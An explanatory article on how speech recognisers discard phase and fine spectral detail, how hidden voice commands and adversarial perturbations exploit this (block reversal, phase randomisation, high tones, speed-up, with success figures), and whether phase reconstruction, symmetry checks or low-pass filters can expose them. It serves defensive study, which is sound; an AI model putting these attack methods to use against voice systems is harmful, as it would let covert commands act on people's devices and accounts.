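# Phase reconstruction of audio as a defence against adversarial speech commands

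## What does a speech recogniser keep of a sound, and what does it discard?

Automatic speech recognition converts recorded speech into text. Voice assistants, dictation software and telephone services use it, and some of them act on the text, for example by unlocking a door or transferring money. An attacker can therefore misuse such a system by playing it a command that bystanders do not recognise as speech. Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, made recordings that people hear as noise but recognisers transcribe as phrases such as "open the door". Travers, Licollari and colleagues (2021), in *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples*, suggested but did not test a defence in which the recogniser's internal representation of the sound is turned back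 into audio for a person to hear. That representation lacks one component of the original sound, the phase, so the defender has to estimate it. Engineers call this step phase reconstruction.

The attack and the countermeasure both depend on the recogniser using much less information than the microphone receives. The front end, the series of calculations between the microphone and the trained model, discards much of the rest. In most systems these calculations are fixed rather than learned, so it is possible to say exactly what they discard.

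### One second of speech, step by step

A microphone produces a continuous voltage, which speech equipment usually measures 16,000 times a second. Samples at this rate can represent frequencies only up to half the rate, 8,000 Hz, called the Nyquist frequency. (For narrowband telephone audio, with 8,000 samples a second, it is 4,000 Hz.) Sampling folds higher frequencies back into the lower range, so a tone at 10,000 Hz produces the same samples as a tone at 6,000 Hz. To prevent this, a low-pass filter blocks high frequencies before the signal is sampled. Abdullah and colleagues put the filter's usual cut-off at 8,000 Hz or above, since most of the content of speech lies below that. Young adults can hear up to nearly 20,000 Hz, so a person in the room can hear frequencies that the recogniser doesn't receive.

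The front end then cuts the 16,000 samples into frames. A typical frame lasts 25 milliseconds (400 samples), and a new one starts every 10 milliseconds (160 samples), so neighbouring frames share 240 samples. One second gives 100 frames once the program pads the ends. The cutting is necessary because speech changes quickly, and a single spectrum of a whole sentence would average its vowels and consonants together, according to Aalto University's online textbook chapter *Spectrogram and the STFT*. The program also multiplies each frame by a window, a smooth bump that falls to zero at both ends, because the cut edges would otherwise look like sudden jumps in the sound.

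Next comes the Fourier transform, which measures how much of each frequency a frame contains. Applied to every frame in turn, it gives the short-time Fourier transform, or STFT. For samples $x$, a window $w$ and a frame of $N$ samples, the entry for the frame that starts at sample $h$ and for frequency bin $k$ is

$$X(h,k)=\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} w_n\,x_{h+n}\,e^{-2\pi i\,nk/N}.$$

With $N=400$ and 16,000 samples a second, bin $k$ stands for a frequency of $40k$ Hz, so bin 25 is 1,000 Hz. Each entry is a complex number $a+ib$, which has a length and an angle:

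$$X(h,k)=a+ib=|X(h,k)|\,e^{i\varphi(h,k)},\qquad |X(h,k)|=\sqrt{a^2+b^2}.$$

The length $|X(h,k)|$ is the magnitude, the strength of that frequency in that frame. The angle $\varphi(h,k)$ is the phase, the component's position in its cycle at the start of the frame. If a steady 1,000 Hz tone starts a quarter of a cycle later (four samples), the magnitude in bin 25 stays the same and the phase shifts by 90 degrees.

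The formula gives 400 bins, but because sound samples are real numbers, the upper half of the bins mirrors the lower half. That leaves 201 distinct entries, from 0 to 8,000 Hz in steps of 40 Hz. This step loses no information, because the 201 entries still contain 400 independent numbers, as many as the frame has samples (the first and last entries have no imaginary part). The documentation of SpeechBrain, an open-source speech toolkit, demonstrates that with suitable windows the inverse transform returns the original signal perfectly.

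The front end loses information when it takes the magnitude of each entry and drops the phase. If a windowed frame is silent except for a single click, all 201 magnitudes are equal. Combining those magnitudes with random phases and transforming back gives a hiss that fills the whole 25 milliseconds, so the magnitudes alone cannot distinguish the click from the hiss. The magnitudes of all frames, set side by side, form the magnitude spectrogram. Neighbouring frames overlap, and the information they share helps narrow down the original sound, but whether more than one sound can still produce the same spectrogram is a harder question.

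The front end then merges the 201 bins into a few dozen bands. It spaces them on the mel scale, a scale of pitch on which equal steps sound equally large to a listener. Aalto University's *The cepstrum, mel-cepstrum and mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs)* uses a common formula for it:

$$m = 2595\,\log_{10}\!\left(1+\frac{f}{700}\right).$$

By this formula, 1,000 Hz is 1,000 mel and 8,000 Hz is only 2,840 mel, so the lowest eighth of the frequency range takes up more than a third of the scale. Eighty bands spaced evenly on the scale are about 50 Hz apart near 1,000 Hz and more than 250 Hz apart at the top. Each band is a triangle of weights. The program multiplies the magnitudes (in many systems, their squares) by these weights and adds the products to get one number per band. This blurs a good deal of detail at high frequencies, where a single tone halfway between two band centres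 gives practically the same mel values as two tones with half its power each, one at each centre.

A recogniser can accept the blur because it can find the words without the fine lines in the spectrum. These lines come from the vibration of the vocal folds and set the pitch. The broad shape of the spectrum carries the formants, the resonances of the mouth and throat that distinguish one vowel from another. In the textbook's recordings, the words remain clear when noise replaces the fine lines, but they disappear completely and leave a buzz when only the lines are kept.

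The last step takes the logarithm of the energies, which compresses their very large range into a manageable one, roughly as human loudness perception does. The logarithm is reversible, so this step discards no information. The output is the log-mel spectrogram.

Older systems also applied a discrete cosine transform to the log-mel values, because neighbouring values tend to rise and fall together, which was awkward for the statistical models of the time. The transform expresses the row of values as a sum of cosine waves, from broad to fine, whose weights are much less correlated. These weights are called mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, or MFCCs, and Davis and Mermelstein introduced them in the early 1980s, according to IEEE's *Mel frequency cepstral coefficient*. The transform is also reversible, but designers kept only the first few coefficients. A typical recipe, from ISIP's course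 page *MEL-FREQUENCY CEPSTRUM*, reduces 24 bands to 12 coefficients and adds the frame's energy, for 13 values in total.

| Stage | Numbers per 10 ms step | Numbers per second | What the stage removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples after filtering | 160 | 16,000 | everything above 8,000 Hz |
| STFT, 201 complex entries | 400 | 40,000 | nothing |
| Magnitudes | 201 | 20,100 | phase |
| Mel bands, with or without the logarithm | 80 | 8,000 | detail within and between bands |
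| Cepstral coefficients | about 13 | about 1,300 | the finer shape of the band profile |

The table shows 201 magnitudes for each step of 160 new samples. There are more magnitudes than new samples because the overlapping frames cover most samples two or three times, so the count alone does not prove that dropping the phase permanently loses information. Reducing the magnitudes to mel bands does lose information, because 80 numbers cannot in general determine 160 samples, and 13 numbers determine even less.

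Many different sounds therefore share the same or nearly the same features, and Abdullah and colleagues based their attack on this. A better model alone does not solve the problem. If two recordings have identical features, the model receives identical input, and no training can make it treat one as speech and the other as noise.

### What current systems take as input

Most new recognisers no longer use MFCCs, but mel spectrograms are still in use. In 2019, three of the twelve commercial and open-source systems tested by Abdullah and colleagues used MFCCs, one used mel-band values without the final cosine transform, and one learned its own features from spectrograms. The makers of the other seven had not disclosed what they used.

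*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022) describes the front end of Whisper, the influential recogniser that OpenAI released that year. The front end takes audio sampled at 16,000 Hz and computes 80 log-mel bands over a 25-millisecond window every 10 milliseconds. This is the recipe above without the cepstral step. The Whisper code also offers 128 bands, as the documentation page *log mel spectrogram* shows. That setting produces 12,800 numbers a second, which is still fewer than the 16,000 samples in the audio.

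Much of the newer work builds on speech language models, which are large language models that accept audio as well as text. The usual design has a speech encoder, a neural network that condenses the features, followed by a small adapter and the language model. The encoders still start from mel features. Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR takes 128 of them per frame, according to the *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026), and its encoder reduces 100 frames a second to 12.5 vectors a second. *FireRedAudio* (2026) describes a model whose encoder starts with the trained weights of Whisper large-v3 and also reads 100 log-mel frames a second. Two recognisers described in November 2026 use mel features too. The one in *VISAI OpenSpeech* (2026) uses 80 bands, with the usual 25-millisecond windows taken every 10 milliseconds. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe first computes log-mel features, according to *High-Throughput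 Serving of Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe with Regime-Aware Megakernels and Kernel Fusion* (2026).

In *LLM can Read Spectrogram*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) simplified this design by removing the encoder, but they kept the mel step and gave 80-band log-mel features almost directly to a language model. This model got an average of 7.12% of words wrong across eight English test sets, compared with 5.61% for the same language model with its trained encoder.

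The clearest exception is the 12-billion-parameter model in Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 family. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the family's two smallest models read mel features, but this one takes the waveform itself in chunks of 640 samples, or 40 milliseconds. It multiplies each chunk by a matrix and passes the result straight to the language model. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) confirms that the resulting vector has 3,840 entries, which is enough to preserve all 640 numbers, including the phase information they carry. Any information that is discarded is lost in the model's learned layers, and the model produces no spectrogram that a defender could turn back into sound.

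Raw input has not clearly improved accuracy. When Fan and colleagues ran this Gemma model on their test sets, without tuning it for the task, it got 3.83% of words wrong on clean read speech, compared with 2.01% for Whisper large-v3. On noisy recordings of meetings, it often refused to transcribe or replied that it detected no speech. These results are better evidence about one general-purpose model than about waveforms as an input, but they give builders of recognisers little reason to quickly abandon mel features.

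A third option is a learned codec, a network that compresses a waveform into a short code from which a second network can rebuild it. Some speech language models, including SpeechGPT and Spirit LM, work with discrete speech tokens, while newer compressors produce continuous values. *Qwen-Audio-VAE Technical Report* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that reduces each second of audio from 24,000 samples to 12.5 vectors of 128 numbers, or 1,600 numbers in total. What such a code discards depends on the training and cannot be worked out in advance from a formula. Knowing that a model uses tokens is not enough to tell what it discards either, because one scheme, dMel, makes its tokens by rounding mel-band values, which have already lost the phase.

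It is often impossible to know which features a closed commercial recogniser uses. For example, OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) introduced the streaming recogniser GPT-Realtime-Whisper without stating its input features. The name suggests that the model descends from Whisper, but a name is weak evidence. Among public designs, the log-mel spectrogram is still the normal input at the end of 2026.

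### Two tasks and two threats

Speech recognition determines what somebody said. Speaker verification checks whether a voice belongs to the person it is supposed to belong to, and banks use it to authenticate customers. Speaker identification picks one voice out of a known group. These systems can run on the same kinds of features as a recogniser. The three speaker-identification designs that Travers and colleagues studied take MFCCs, spectrograms and raw waveforms respectively. But success at one task does not imply success at the other, so a system may transcribe a command correctly and still reject the speaker. Some recognisers also label the turns in a conversation as speaker 1, speaker 2 and so on. The *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026) makes explicit that these labels separate the voices within one recording and do not attach them to real people, so this labelling is neither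 verification nor identification.

There are also two different ways to attack a recogniser through sound. A hidden voice command is a whole command disguised as noise. The attacker takes an ordinary recording of, say, "turn on the computer" and distorts it until people no longer understand it, while keeping its features close to those of the original. An adversarial perturbation is a small change added to normal-sounding speech or music, computed so that the model gives a wrong transcript, which may be one the attacker chose. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) review a line of such attacks in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* and report that Whisper remains highly vulnerable to them. The difference matters for exposing an attack by listening. The words of a hidden command are in the part of the sound that the front end keeps, so a person who heard only that part might understand them. In a perturbed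 recording, the attacker's words come from the model's mistake, so they may not be there for any human to hear.

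## How can a command that sounds like noise still be recognised?

In 2015 and 2016, researchers built hidden voice commands from the features of spoken phrases. In 2019, Abdullah and colleagues published a quicker method, which distorts an ordinary recording in ways that affect a recogniser less than a human listener.

### Rebuilding a command from its features

*Cocaine Noodles* (Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) describes a program called an audio mangler. It computes the MFCCs of a spoken command, then runs the calculation backwards to produce a new sound, using noise to fill in what the coefficients lack. The new sound keeps the coefficients mostly intact but loses much of the other information a listener might have used.

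Four settings control how much of the original command survives: the length of the frames, the step between them, the number of mel bands and the number of coefficients. Coarser settings make the result harder for both people and machines to recognise, so the attacker looks for a setting at which the machine still recognises the command but people don't. Two of the researchers listened to about 500 candidates each and picked 105 for paid online workers to transcribe. The commands they finally selected all worked on Google Now, the assistant on a Samsung phone 30 centimetres from the loudspeakers. More than 95% of the workers transcribed the original "OK Google" perfectly. For the mangled version, the median transcript contained as many errors as the phrase has speech sounds.

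A year later, in *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues repeated the attack on Google's updated recogniser, this time with background noise and two phones about three metres from the loudspeakers. They counted a worker's transcript as correct if it conveyed the meaning of the command.

| Command | Phones, normal version | Phones, obfuscated version | People, normal version | People, obfuscated version |
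|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

The attack worked very well for "OK Google" but failed completely for "Call 911", which people understood better than the phones did. The researchers had chosen that recording because they thought it was unintelligible, so attackers can't reliably judge by ear whether a command is hidden. The researchers later suspected that the workers recognised the phrase because it is so familiar to Americans.

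Carlini and colleagues also built a much stronger attack on CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser whose inner workings they knew in full. Instead of starting from a recording, their program searched frame by frame for audio samples that would score well against Sphinx's statistical descriptions of each part of each speech sound. It aimed for only four frames per speech sound, compared with a dozen or so in normal speech, because people depend on those durations much more than Sphinx does. Sphinx recognised one such command in 82 of 100 playings from half a metre away. Of 377 human transcripts, only one had the right meaning. When the researchers placed a hidden phrase between two normally spoken ones, only 24% of listeners tried to transcribe it.

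That attack took 32 hours to compute one command for one loudspeaker, and it needed full knowledge of an older kind of model. The mangler needs no such knowledge. Its second half turns features into sound, the same operation that Travers and colleagues later suggested as a defence. Judging by the figures for "OK Google", people may not understand the output even when the features come from real speech.

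### Four alterations to the waveform

Abdullah and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows how recognisers usually compute features but nothing about the particular model. The attacker has a recording that the target transcribes correctly, and can play sound about a foot from the device, perhaps through a hijacked smart speaker. The attacker alters the recording in one or more of four ways.

**Reversing short blocks.** The program cuts the recording into blocks of a few milliseconds and plays each block backwards, leaving the blocks in their original order. This exploits the step in which the front end discards phase. If a block has samples $x_0,\dots,x_{N-1}$ and Fourier transform $X(k)$, the reversed block has the transform

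$$Y(k)=e^{-2\pi i(N-1)k/N}\,\overline{X(k)},\qquad\text{so}\qquad |Y(k)|=|X(k)|.$$

The bar flips the sign of the phase, and the factor in front has length 1, so every magnitude stays the same.

This equality holds for a block on its own, however, and the recogniser never analyses the block on its own. Its frames last about 25 milliseconds, and the blocks in the attack last 1 to 3 milliseconds, so each frame contains many reversed blocks, and the joins between them do change its magnitudes. A steady tone shows by how much. If its frequency is $f$ and the blocks have length $B$, reversal turns it into a set of tones at the frequencies $|f+m/B|$, one for each whole number $m$, with relative amplitudes

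$$\left|\frac{\sin \pi u}{\pi u}\right|,\qquad u=2fB+m.$$

With 1-millisecond blocks, 57% of the power of a 1,200 Hz tone moves to 800 Hz and 25% moves to 1,800 Hz, while less than 2% stays at 1,200 Hz. In general, the strongest new tone lies within $1/(2B)$ of the old one, where $B$ is the block length. This limit is 500 Hz for 1-millisecond blocks, about 150 Hz for 3.36-millisecond blocks and 20 Hz for blocks as long as a frame.

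Abdullah and colleagues describe the features of attack audio as virtually identical to those of normal speech. That can't be right for the shortest blocks, which by this arithmetic move energy across many mel bands. Recognition must then depend partly on the model's tolerance for damaged speech. Because the features differ, a model could in principle learn to tell such audio from an ordinary recording.

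To randomise the phase, the program transforms each block, keeps the magnitudes, gives every entry a random phase and transforms back. This exploits the same step of the front end as reversal, and the same reservation about blocks and frames applies.

**Adding high tones.** The program adds loud sine waves above 8,000 Hz, which people hear but the low-pass filter removes. The other three alterations rearrange or shorten the speech itself, so no filter can undo them.

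**Speeding up.** The program discards samples to speed up the words while keeping the spectrum about the same. No step of the front end undoes this, but the command is still recognised because designers build recognisers to follow fast talkers. The extra speed mainly makes it harder for a listener to understand the words despite the other alterations.

The attacker generates several versions with different settings, submits them to the target system and keeps the worst-sounding one that the system still transcribes correctly. Each version takes a fraction of a second to make. For the commercial systems, fewer than ten attempts were enough to find one that worked. For systems the researchers ran on their own computers, with no limit on attempts, they altered each word separately and tried the combinations, since some words remain recognisable under more distortion than others.

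### What the recognisers accepted

The twelve systems were ten speech recognisers and two Microsoft services that recognise speakers. Abdullah and colleagues report 100% success for every phrase when they submitted the audio as a file. For the speech recognisers, this means that each system correctly transcribed at least one altered version of each phrase. In total they produced about 20,000 correctly transcribed samples. The Microsoft services, each tested with six voices, attributed every altered recording to the original speaker, so the alterations preserve the words and much of what identifies a voice.

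Playing the samples through a loudspeaker into a microphone is a harder test, because the equipment and the room distort the sound further. The researchers tested seven of the ten speech recognisers this way. For most systems, they used the most distorted working version of each of four commands, such as "pay money" and "open the door".

| System | Samples transcribed in full | Shortest block (ms) |
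|---|---|---|
| Bing Speech API | 4 of 4 | 3.36 |
| Google Speech API | 4 of 4 | 1.47 |
| Houndify | 3 of 4 | 1.00 |
| IBM Speech API | 3 of 4 | 2.42 |
| Wit.ai Speech API | 2 of 4 | 1.94 |
| Mozilla DeepSpeech | 15 of 15 | 2.00 |
| Kaldi-DNN, speech also sped up | 4 of 4 | 1.00 |

The first five rows are commercial services, which together transcribed 16 of 20 samples. The last two are open-source programs with perfect scores, but the DeepSpeech samples were selected at random and were not the most distorted ones. Kaldi-DNN transcribed none of the samples the researchers played first and succeeded only after they substituted less distorted ones with longer blocks, so the 1.00 in its row may not be a block length that worked through the air.

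All the samples in the table used block reversal. Random phase often worked too, but less reliably. It requires a Fourier transform, and Abdullah and colleagues attribute the lower reliability to not knowing the settings of the target recogniser's own transform. Reversal needs no transform, and its blocks don't have to line up with the recogniser's frames.

No system correctly transcribed a recording with blocks shorter than 1 millisecond, and any system that accepted one block length also accepted all the longer ones. Neither rule can hold for the very shortest blocks, because a block of one audio sample is the same backwards as forwards, so the recording must become clear again somewhere below 1 millisecond. The limit presumably applies only to the range of lengths that the researchers tried.

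They also checked whether a voice-activity detector would stop the attack. These detectors separate speech from silence and noise, and many systems run one first to save computing. A standard telephony detector, ITU-T G.729, located the speech correctly in all 36 attack files, so a detector of this kind would pass the audio on to the recogniser.

The three attack papers tested systems from 2019 or earlier, so their results are not direct evidence about Whisper or the speech language models of 2026. A defender would have to test those separately, and it is hard to guess what the results would be. The log-mel front end has changed little, and Abdullah and colleagues blamed Kaldi-DNN's early failures on training data that contained too little noise, which suggests that a model trained on more varied audio might recognise more heavily distorted commands. But some newer models refuse to transcribe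 audio that they don't treat as speech, as Gemma did with noisy meetings.

### Can people really not understand it?

Abdullah and colleagues ran no formal listening test. They argued that a small study would be anecdotal, and that online workers like those in the earlier studies differ too much in age, hearing, first language and equipment. They relied instead on published psychoacoustics, the study of how people perceive sound. They mainly claimed that people hear a signal with abrupt breaks as noise, and that loud high frequencies draw attention away from the speech underneath. According to their table, the samples they played through the air had no added high-frequency tones, so for those samples the argument depends mostly on the first claim.

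Breaks alone don't make speech unintelligible. Saberi and Perrott (1999), in *Cognitive restoration of reversed speech*, cut a spoken sentence into segments of 20 to 300 milliseconds, reversed each one without smoothing the edges, and found that speech was surprisingly resistant to this. Only seven listeners rated the clarity of one sentence, but later work with better measures supports their finding. Ueda, Nakajima and colleagues (2017), in *Intelligibility of locally time-reversed speech*, tested 117 native listeners of English, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Listeners understood almost everything when segments were shorter than 45 milliseconds, and half at 66 to 82 milliseconds, depending on the language.

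Those segments are at least ten times as long as most of the blocks in the attack. Gotoh, Tohyama and Houtgast (2017) ran the closest test in *The effect of permutations of time samples in the speech waveform*, reversing speech in pieces from 1/8 of a millisecond to about two seconds long. Listeners understood everything at the shortest lengths and essentially nothing at around 1 millisecond. They again understood essentially everything from 4 to 32 milliseconds, but nothing above about 100 milliseconds.

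The tone calculation accounts for the dip at 1 millisecond. Reversing blocks of that length moves energy by up to 500 Hz, enough to scramble the formants and therefore the vowels. Much shorter blocks leave the lower frequencies nearly untouched, and blocks of 4 milliseconds or more shift energy by no more than 125 Hz. John Hershey gave a similar explanation in a 2001 post to a mailing list on hearing, saying that the best block for a listener is shorter than a speech sound but long enough to resolve the formants. Above 100 milliseconds, reversal puts the speech sounds themselves in the wrong order. That would also hide a command from people, but it is useless to the attacker because the recogniser's frames are much shorter and would also arrive in the wrong order.

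The attack can use only a narrow range of block lengths, from about 1 millisecond, where recognisers began to transcribe the speech, to about 4, where people understand nearly everything. The Houndify samples, at 1.00 millisecond, fall where listeners understood almost nothing. The samples for Bing, at 3.36 milliseconds, are close to the length at which speech becomes clear again, so it is doubtful that they were well hidden. The recommended search for a working sample also includes versions that people could probably understand. It starts at 1 millisecond and goes up in steps of half a millisecond, so the last four of ten versions have blocks of 4 milliseconds or more. The figure of 20,000 counts recordings that machines transcribed correctly, and nobody knows how many of them people would have failed to understand.

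The comparison is inexact because Gotoh and colleagues blended overlapping pieces into each other, while the attack uses blocks with hard edges. The clicks at those edges add noise that probably makes the attack audio somewhat harder to follow.

Research on phase supports a similar conclusion about the second alteration. The traditional view is that intelligibility depends mainly on magnitudes when the analysis window lasts 20 to 40 milliseconds, and mainly on phase in much longer windows. Kazama, Gotoh, Tohyama and Houtgast (2010) found that phase also matters in very short windows, below about 4 milliseconds. Peer and Gerkmann (2021), in *Intelligibility Prediction of Speech Reconstructed From Its Magnitude or Phase*, note that with frames under 2 milliseconds, phase alone is enough to rebuild intelligible speech. A 1-millisecond block at 16,000 samples a second has only nine magnitudes,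 spaced 1,000 Hz apart, which is too coarse to show the formants. That detail has to be in the phases, so randomising them destroys it.

Scrambling the phase of speech does much less harm to intelligibility in segments as short as a recogniser's frame than in longer ones. In *Robustness of speech intelligibility at moderate levels of spectral degradation* (2017), Broussard, Hickok and Saberi divided sentences into segments and degraded the phases while leaving the magnitudes alone. With 30-millisecond segments, even the strongest degradation they tried left the words intelligible. The same degradation in 250-millisecond segments made them unintelligible. Scrambling the phases spreads a segment's energy over its whole duration. In a 30-millisecond segment, that energy mostly stays within one speech sound, but a 250-millisecond segment can contain several. Only five listeners were tested at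 each segment length, and the phases were never completely random, but the difference was large.

An attacker who scrambles the phase leaves the magnitudes in place, and in 30-millisecond windows those are enough for a listener to understand the speech. Paliwal and Alsteris (2005), in *On the usefulness of STFT phase spectrum in human listening tests*, found that even in short windows phase can contribute as much to intelligibility as magnitude, provided that the window shape and other settings are right. The two findings are compatible because Paliwal and Alsteris rebuilt speech from one component at a time, so they measured what phase can convey by itself.

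None of these experiments combined very short blocks with faster speech, as the attack sometimes does. *Perceptual restoration of locally time-reversed speech* suggests that faster speech would help the attacker. In that study of Japanese words, listeners' scores for telling the words apart fell from 2.65 to 2.06 for slow speech as the reversed segments grew longer, and from 2.26 to 0.65 for fast speech. Laboratory listeners also know they are hearing speech and try to understand it. A person who hears two seconds of harsh noise from a loudspeaker across the room has no reason to try, so a command that a careful listener could make out may still go unnoticed.

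## What was proposed, and what did its authors test?

A bystander hears only the sound in the room, but whoever runs the recogniser can also examine the filtered audio, the spectrogram and every other intermediate result on the way to the model. Travers and colleagues built their paper on this difference and describe three checks a defender could make at these stages. They examined two of them and suggested the third, turning the spectrogram back into sound, without testing it.

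### An attack has to pass at every stage

The paper is mainly about voice biometrics, where an attacker uses an adversarial perturbation to make a system mistake one speaker for another. In most earlier work on such attacks, researchers assumed that the defender could only listen, so they aimed for changes that people cannot hear. Travers and colleagues object that nobody can verify that a change is inaudible, because audibility varies with the listener's training and hearing, the equipment, the volume and the background noise. They also argue that inaudibility is not enough, because a change that nobody hears may still stand out in a spectrogram.

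They use three other terms instead. A recording is *plausible* if a listener would accept it as an ordinary recording. Plausibility is easier for the attacker to achieve than inaudibility, because the listener has no original to compare the recording with, and a little hiss or a slightly dull voice is normal on a telephone line. An attack is *covert* if the defender's checks on the processing do not reveal it. An attack that is both plausible and covert is *surreptitious*.

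Travers and colleagues could make surreptitious examples when they had full knowledge of the target model, by optimising for several stages of the processing at once. They had online workers judge the results by ear. They found such examples hard to make without full knowledge of the model. This gives some support to checking several stages, since each check adds a condition the attacker must meet.

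Hidden voice commands do poorly by this standard because their harsh noise is not plausible as speech. An operator who plays back a logged recording transcribed as "pay money" and hears noise already has reason to be suspicious. But the operator can't tell from the noise alone whether somebody disguised those words or the recogniser made a mistake. A reconstruction in which the words were audible would show that somebody had disguised them.

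### From the spectrogram back to a voice

The proposal starts from a spoken command $c$ that an attacker has covered with noise $n$. The recogniser's front end applies a filter $F$ to the mixture and computes a spectrogram $S$. The defender takes this spectrogram and applies an approximate inverse, written here as $\tilde S^{-1}$, which estimates the missing phase and produces a waveform. In symbols, the hope is that

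$$\tilde S^{-1}\Bigl(S\bigl(F(c+n)\bigr)\Bigr)\approx c.$$

A person then listens to the result. If the approximation is good, the person hears the command that the machine acted on.

Travers and colleagues give two reasons to expect this. One is that the filter removes the noise before the front end computes the spectrogram. For a linear filter $F$, a command $c$ and noise $n$, $F(c+n)=F(c)+F(n)$, so the argument holds only if the filter leaves the command nearly unchanged and removes almost all of the noise.

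Whether a filter can remove the attacker's noise depends on the noise's frequencies. Suppose the attacker adds a 12,000 Hz tone with 100 times the power of the speech. A low-pass filter that cuts the tone by 60 decibels, to a millionth of its power, leaves it with one ten-thousandth of the power of the speech, which nobody would notice. If the attacker instead adds white noise, spread evenly from 0 to 24,000 Hz, a low-pass filter at 8,000 Hz removes two thirds of its power. The part that overlaps with the speech remains in the spectrogram and in any sound the defender makes from it.

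One argument for the assumption is that noise within the speech range hides commands poorly. Abdullah and colleagues point out that people are good at picking speech out of noise, and that recognisers do worse as the noise grows. If added noise hides a command from people without affecting the recogniser, the recogniser's front end probably discards most of that noise. High-pitched tones fit this description well.

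The other reason Travers and colleagues give is that, under certain conditions, the spectrogram is a bijection, meaning that each sound has its own spectrogram and each spectrogram belongs to a single sound. They take the conditions from Sturmel and Daudet (2011), *Signal Reconstruction from STFT magnitude*, a review of methods for rebuilding signals without phase. The review treats uniqueness as an open issue, so it is weaker support than the word "bijection" suggests. Even in the best case, a waveform and its upside-down copy have the same magnitudes, although they sound the same to a listener. The argument also applies only to full magnitude spectrograms, not to the mel spectrograms that most recognisers use.

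The two reasons combine less well than they first appear to. If the filter has removed the noise, the defender can play the filtered waveform, which still has its phase, and doesn't need the spectrogram. If the disguise survives the filter, even a perfect inverse returns the disguised sound. Reconstruction therefore adds something only if the disguise survives the filter but leaves little trace in the spectrogram, so that the estimated phase replaces the attacker's, or if the defender has kept the spectrogram and thrown away the audio.

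Travers and colleagues write that they "did not test this hypothesis experimentally", and their listening study used other recordings. No later test of the proposal appears to have been published as of December 2026, so it is still unknown whether people can understand a hidden command after this treatment.

In a simple test, one group of listeners would transcribe the attack recordings and another would transcribe the versions rebuilt from their spectrograms. Phase reconstruction can itself damage speech, so a third group would need to transcribe ordinary commands rebuilt in the same way, to show whether poor scores were due to the algorithm or the attack. No listener should hear the same phrase twice, because people understand distorted speech much better once they know what it says.

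### Comparing the two halves of the spectrum

One of the two checks that Travers and colleagues did examine uses the mirror symmetry between the lower and upper frequency bins. In an $N$-point transform of a sound,

$$X(N-k)=\overline{X(k)},\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad |X(N-k)|=|X(k)|.$$

With 400 bins, for example, bins 25 and 375 always have the same magnitude. An attacker who perturbs the spectrogram directly, as if it were an image, will usually change the two bins by different amounts. The defender only has to compare the two halves of the spectrogram. If they differ, somebody must have edited the spectrogram after the transform.

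Such an edit also loses some of its effect if the attacker plays it through a loudspeaker. If the attacker adds a small amount to bin 25 and leaves bin 375 alone, the inverse transform gives complex numbers, and a loudspeaker can play only their real part. Dropping the imaginary part spreads the edit over both bins at half its original size, so the model receives a different input from the one the attacker computed.

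An attacker who knows about the symmetry check can easily avoid it by computing the change for bins 0 to 200 and copying it to the mirrored bins. The check is therefore useful mainly for catching careless attacks, or for showing that an attack from the research literature never existed as a sound. Travers and colleagues consider an adaptive attacker in an appendix.

Because the frames overlap, the complex STFT contains far more numbers than the audio has samples, so most arrays of that size do not correspond to any sound, even if every frame is perfectly symmetric. This allows a stricter test than checking symmetry. A defender who has the complex values can transform them into a waveform and back, and any difference reveals an edit, even if the attacker copied the change into the mirrored bins.

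Neither comparison can detect a hidden voice command that comes through a microphone. The microphone delivers real-valued samples, whatever the attacker did to the recording, so the front end computes a symmetric and consistent spectrogram from them. Many programs also save time by computing only the 201 distinct entries, which leaves no second half to compare. The symmetry check protects against an attacker who has already broken into the system and can write to the recogniser's internal data.

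### Limiting the high frequencies

Finally, Travers and colleagues tested which frequencies a perturbation depends on by measuring how well an attack worked after a low-pass filter removed the highest ones. Speech has little energy near 8,000 Hz, so a change there can influence a model without disturbing much of the voice. The figures are for 1,000 iterations, or rounds of adjusting the perturbation to make the model fail.

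| Filter | Model's accuracy under attack | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 68.7% |
| Low-pass at 7,000 Hz | 79.3% | 20.7% |
| Low-pass at 6,500 Hz | 92% | 8% |

Filtering out frequencies above 7,000 Hz prevented more than two thirds of the errors, and lowering the limit to 6,500 Hz prevented more than half of the rest. This is a large effect for such a simple measure. People can understand telephone audio, which has nothing above 4,000 Hz, so the result suggests that the attack depended heavily on frequencies that contribute little to understanding speech.

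The benefit may be smaller for a speech recogniser that uses mel features. At 16,000 samples a second, the range from 6,500 to 8,000 Hz takes up almost a fifth of a linear spectrogram but only 7.5% of the mel scale. A front end with 80 evenly spaced mel bands has about six in that range, so an attacker already has fewer features to alter there. An attacker can also put the perturbation at lower frequencies, where it is easier to hear, or run the search for longer. The results show that the limit makes an attack harder, but not that it would stop a determined attacker.

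A limit at 6,500 Hz works little better against hidden commands than the ordinary filter at 8,000 Hz. Both remove the added high tones, but neither undoes block reversal, which scrambles the speech within its own frequency range.

### Covered with noise, or made into noise?

Abdullah and colleagues made most of their recordings by altering the speech itself, not by adding noise to it as the proposal describes. The proposal's description may come from their abstract, which calls hidden commands "audio obscured by noise". Later in the paper, they explain that their attack gets past voice-activity detectors because "we did not introduce additional noise". This is slightly too strong, since one of the attack's four possible alterations is to add high tones, but the other three change only the speech.

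This matters for the formula, because a rearranged command has no separate $n$ for the filter to remove. If $R$ stands for the rearrangement, the recogniser receives $R(c)$, and the defender listens to

$$\tilde S^{-1}\Bigl(S\bigl(F(R(c))\bigr)\Bigr).$$

For $R(c)$ to sound like $c$, its spectrogram has to be close to that of $c$. This does not depend on filtering out noise. The samples that worked over the air relied on block reversal and had no added tones, so the argument about the filter does not apply to them.

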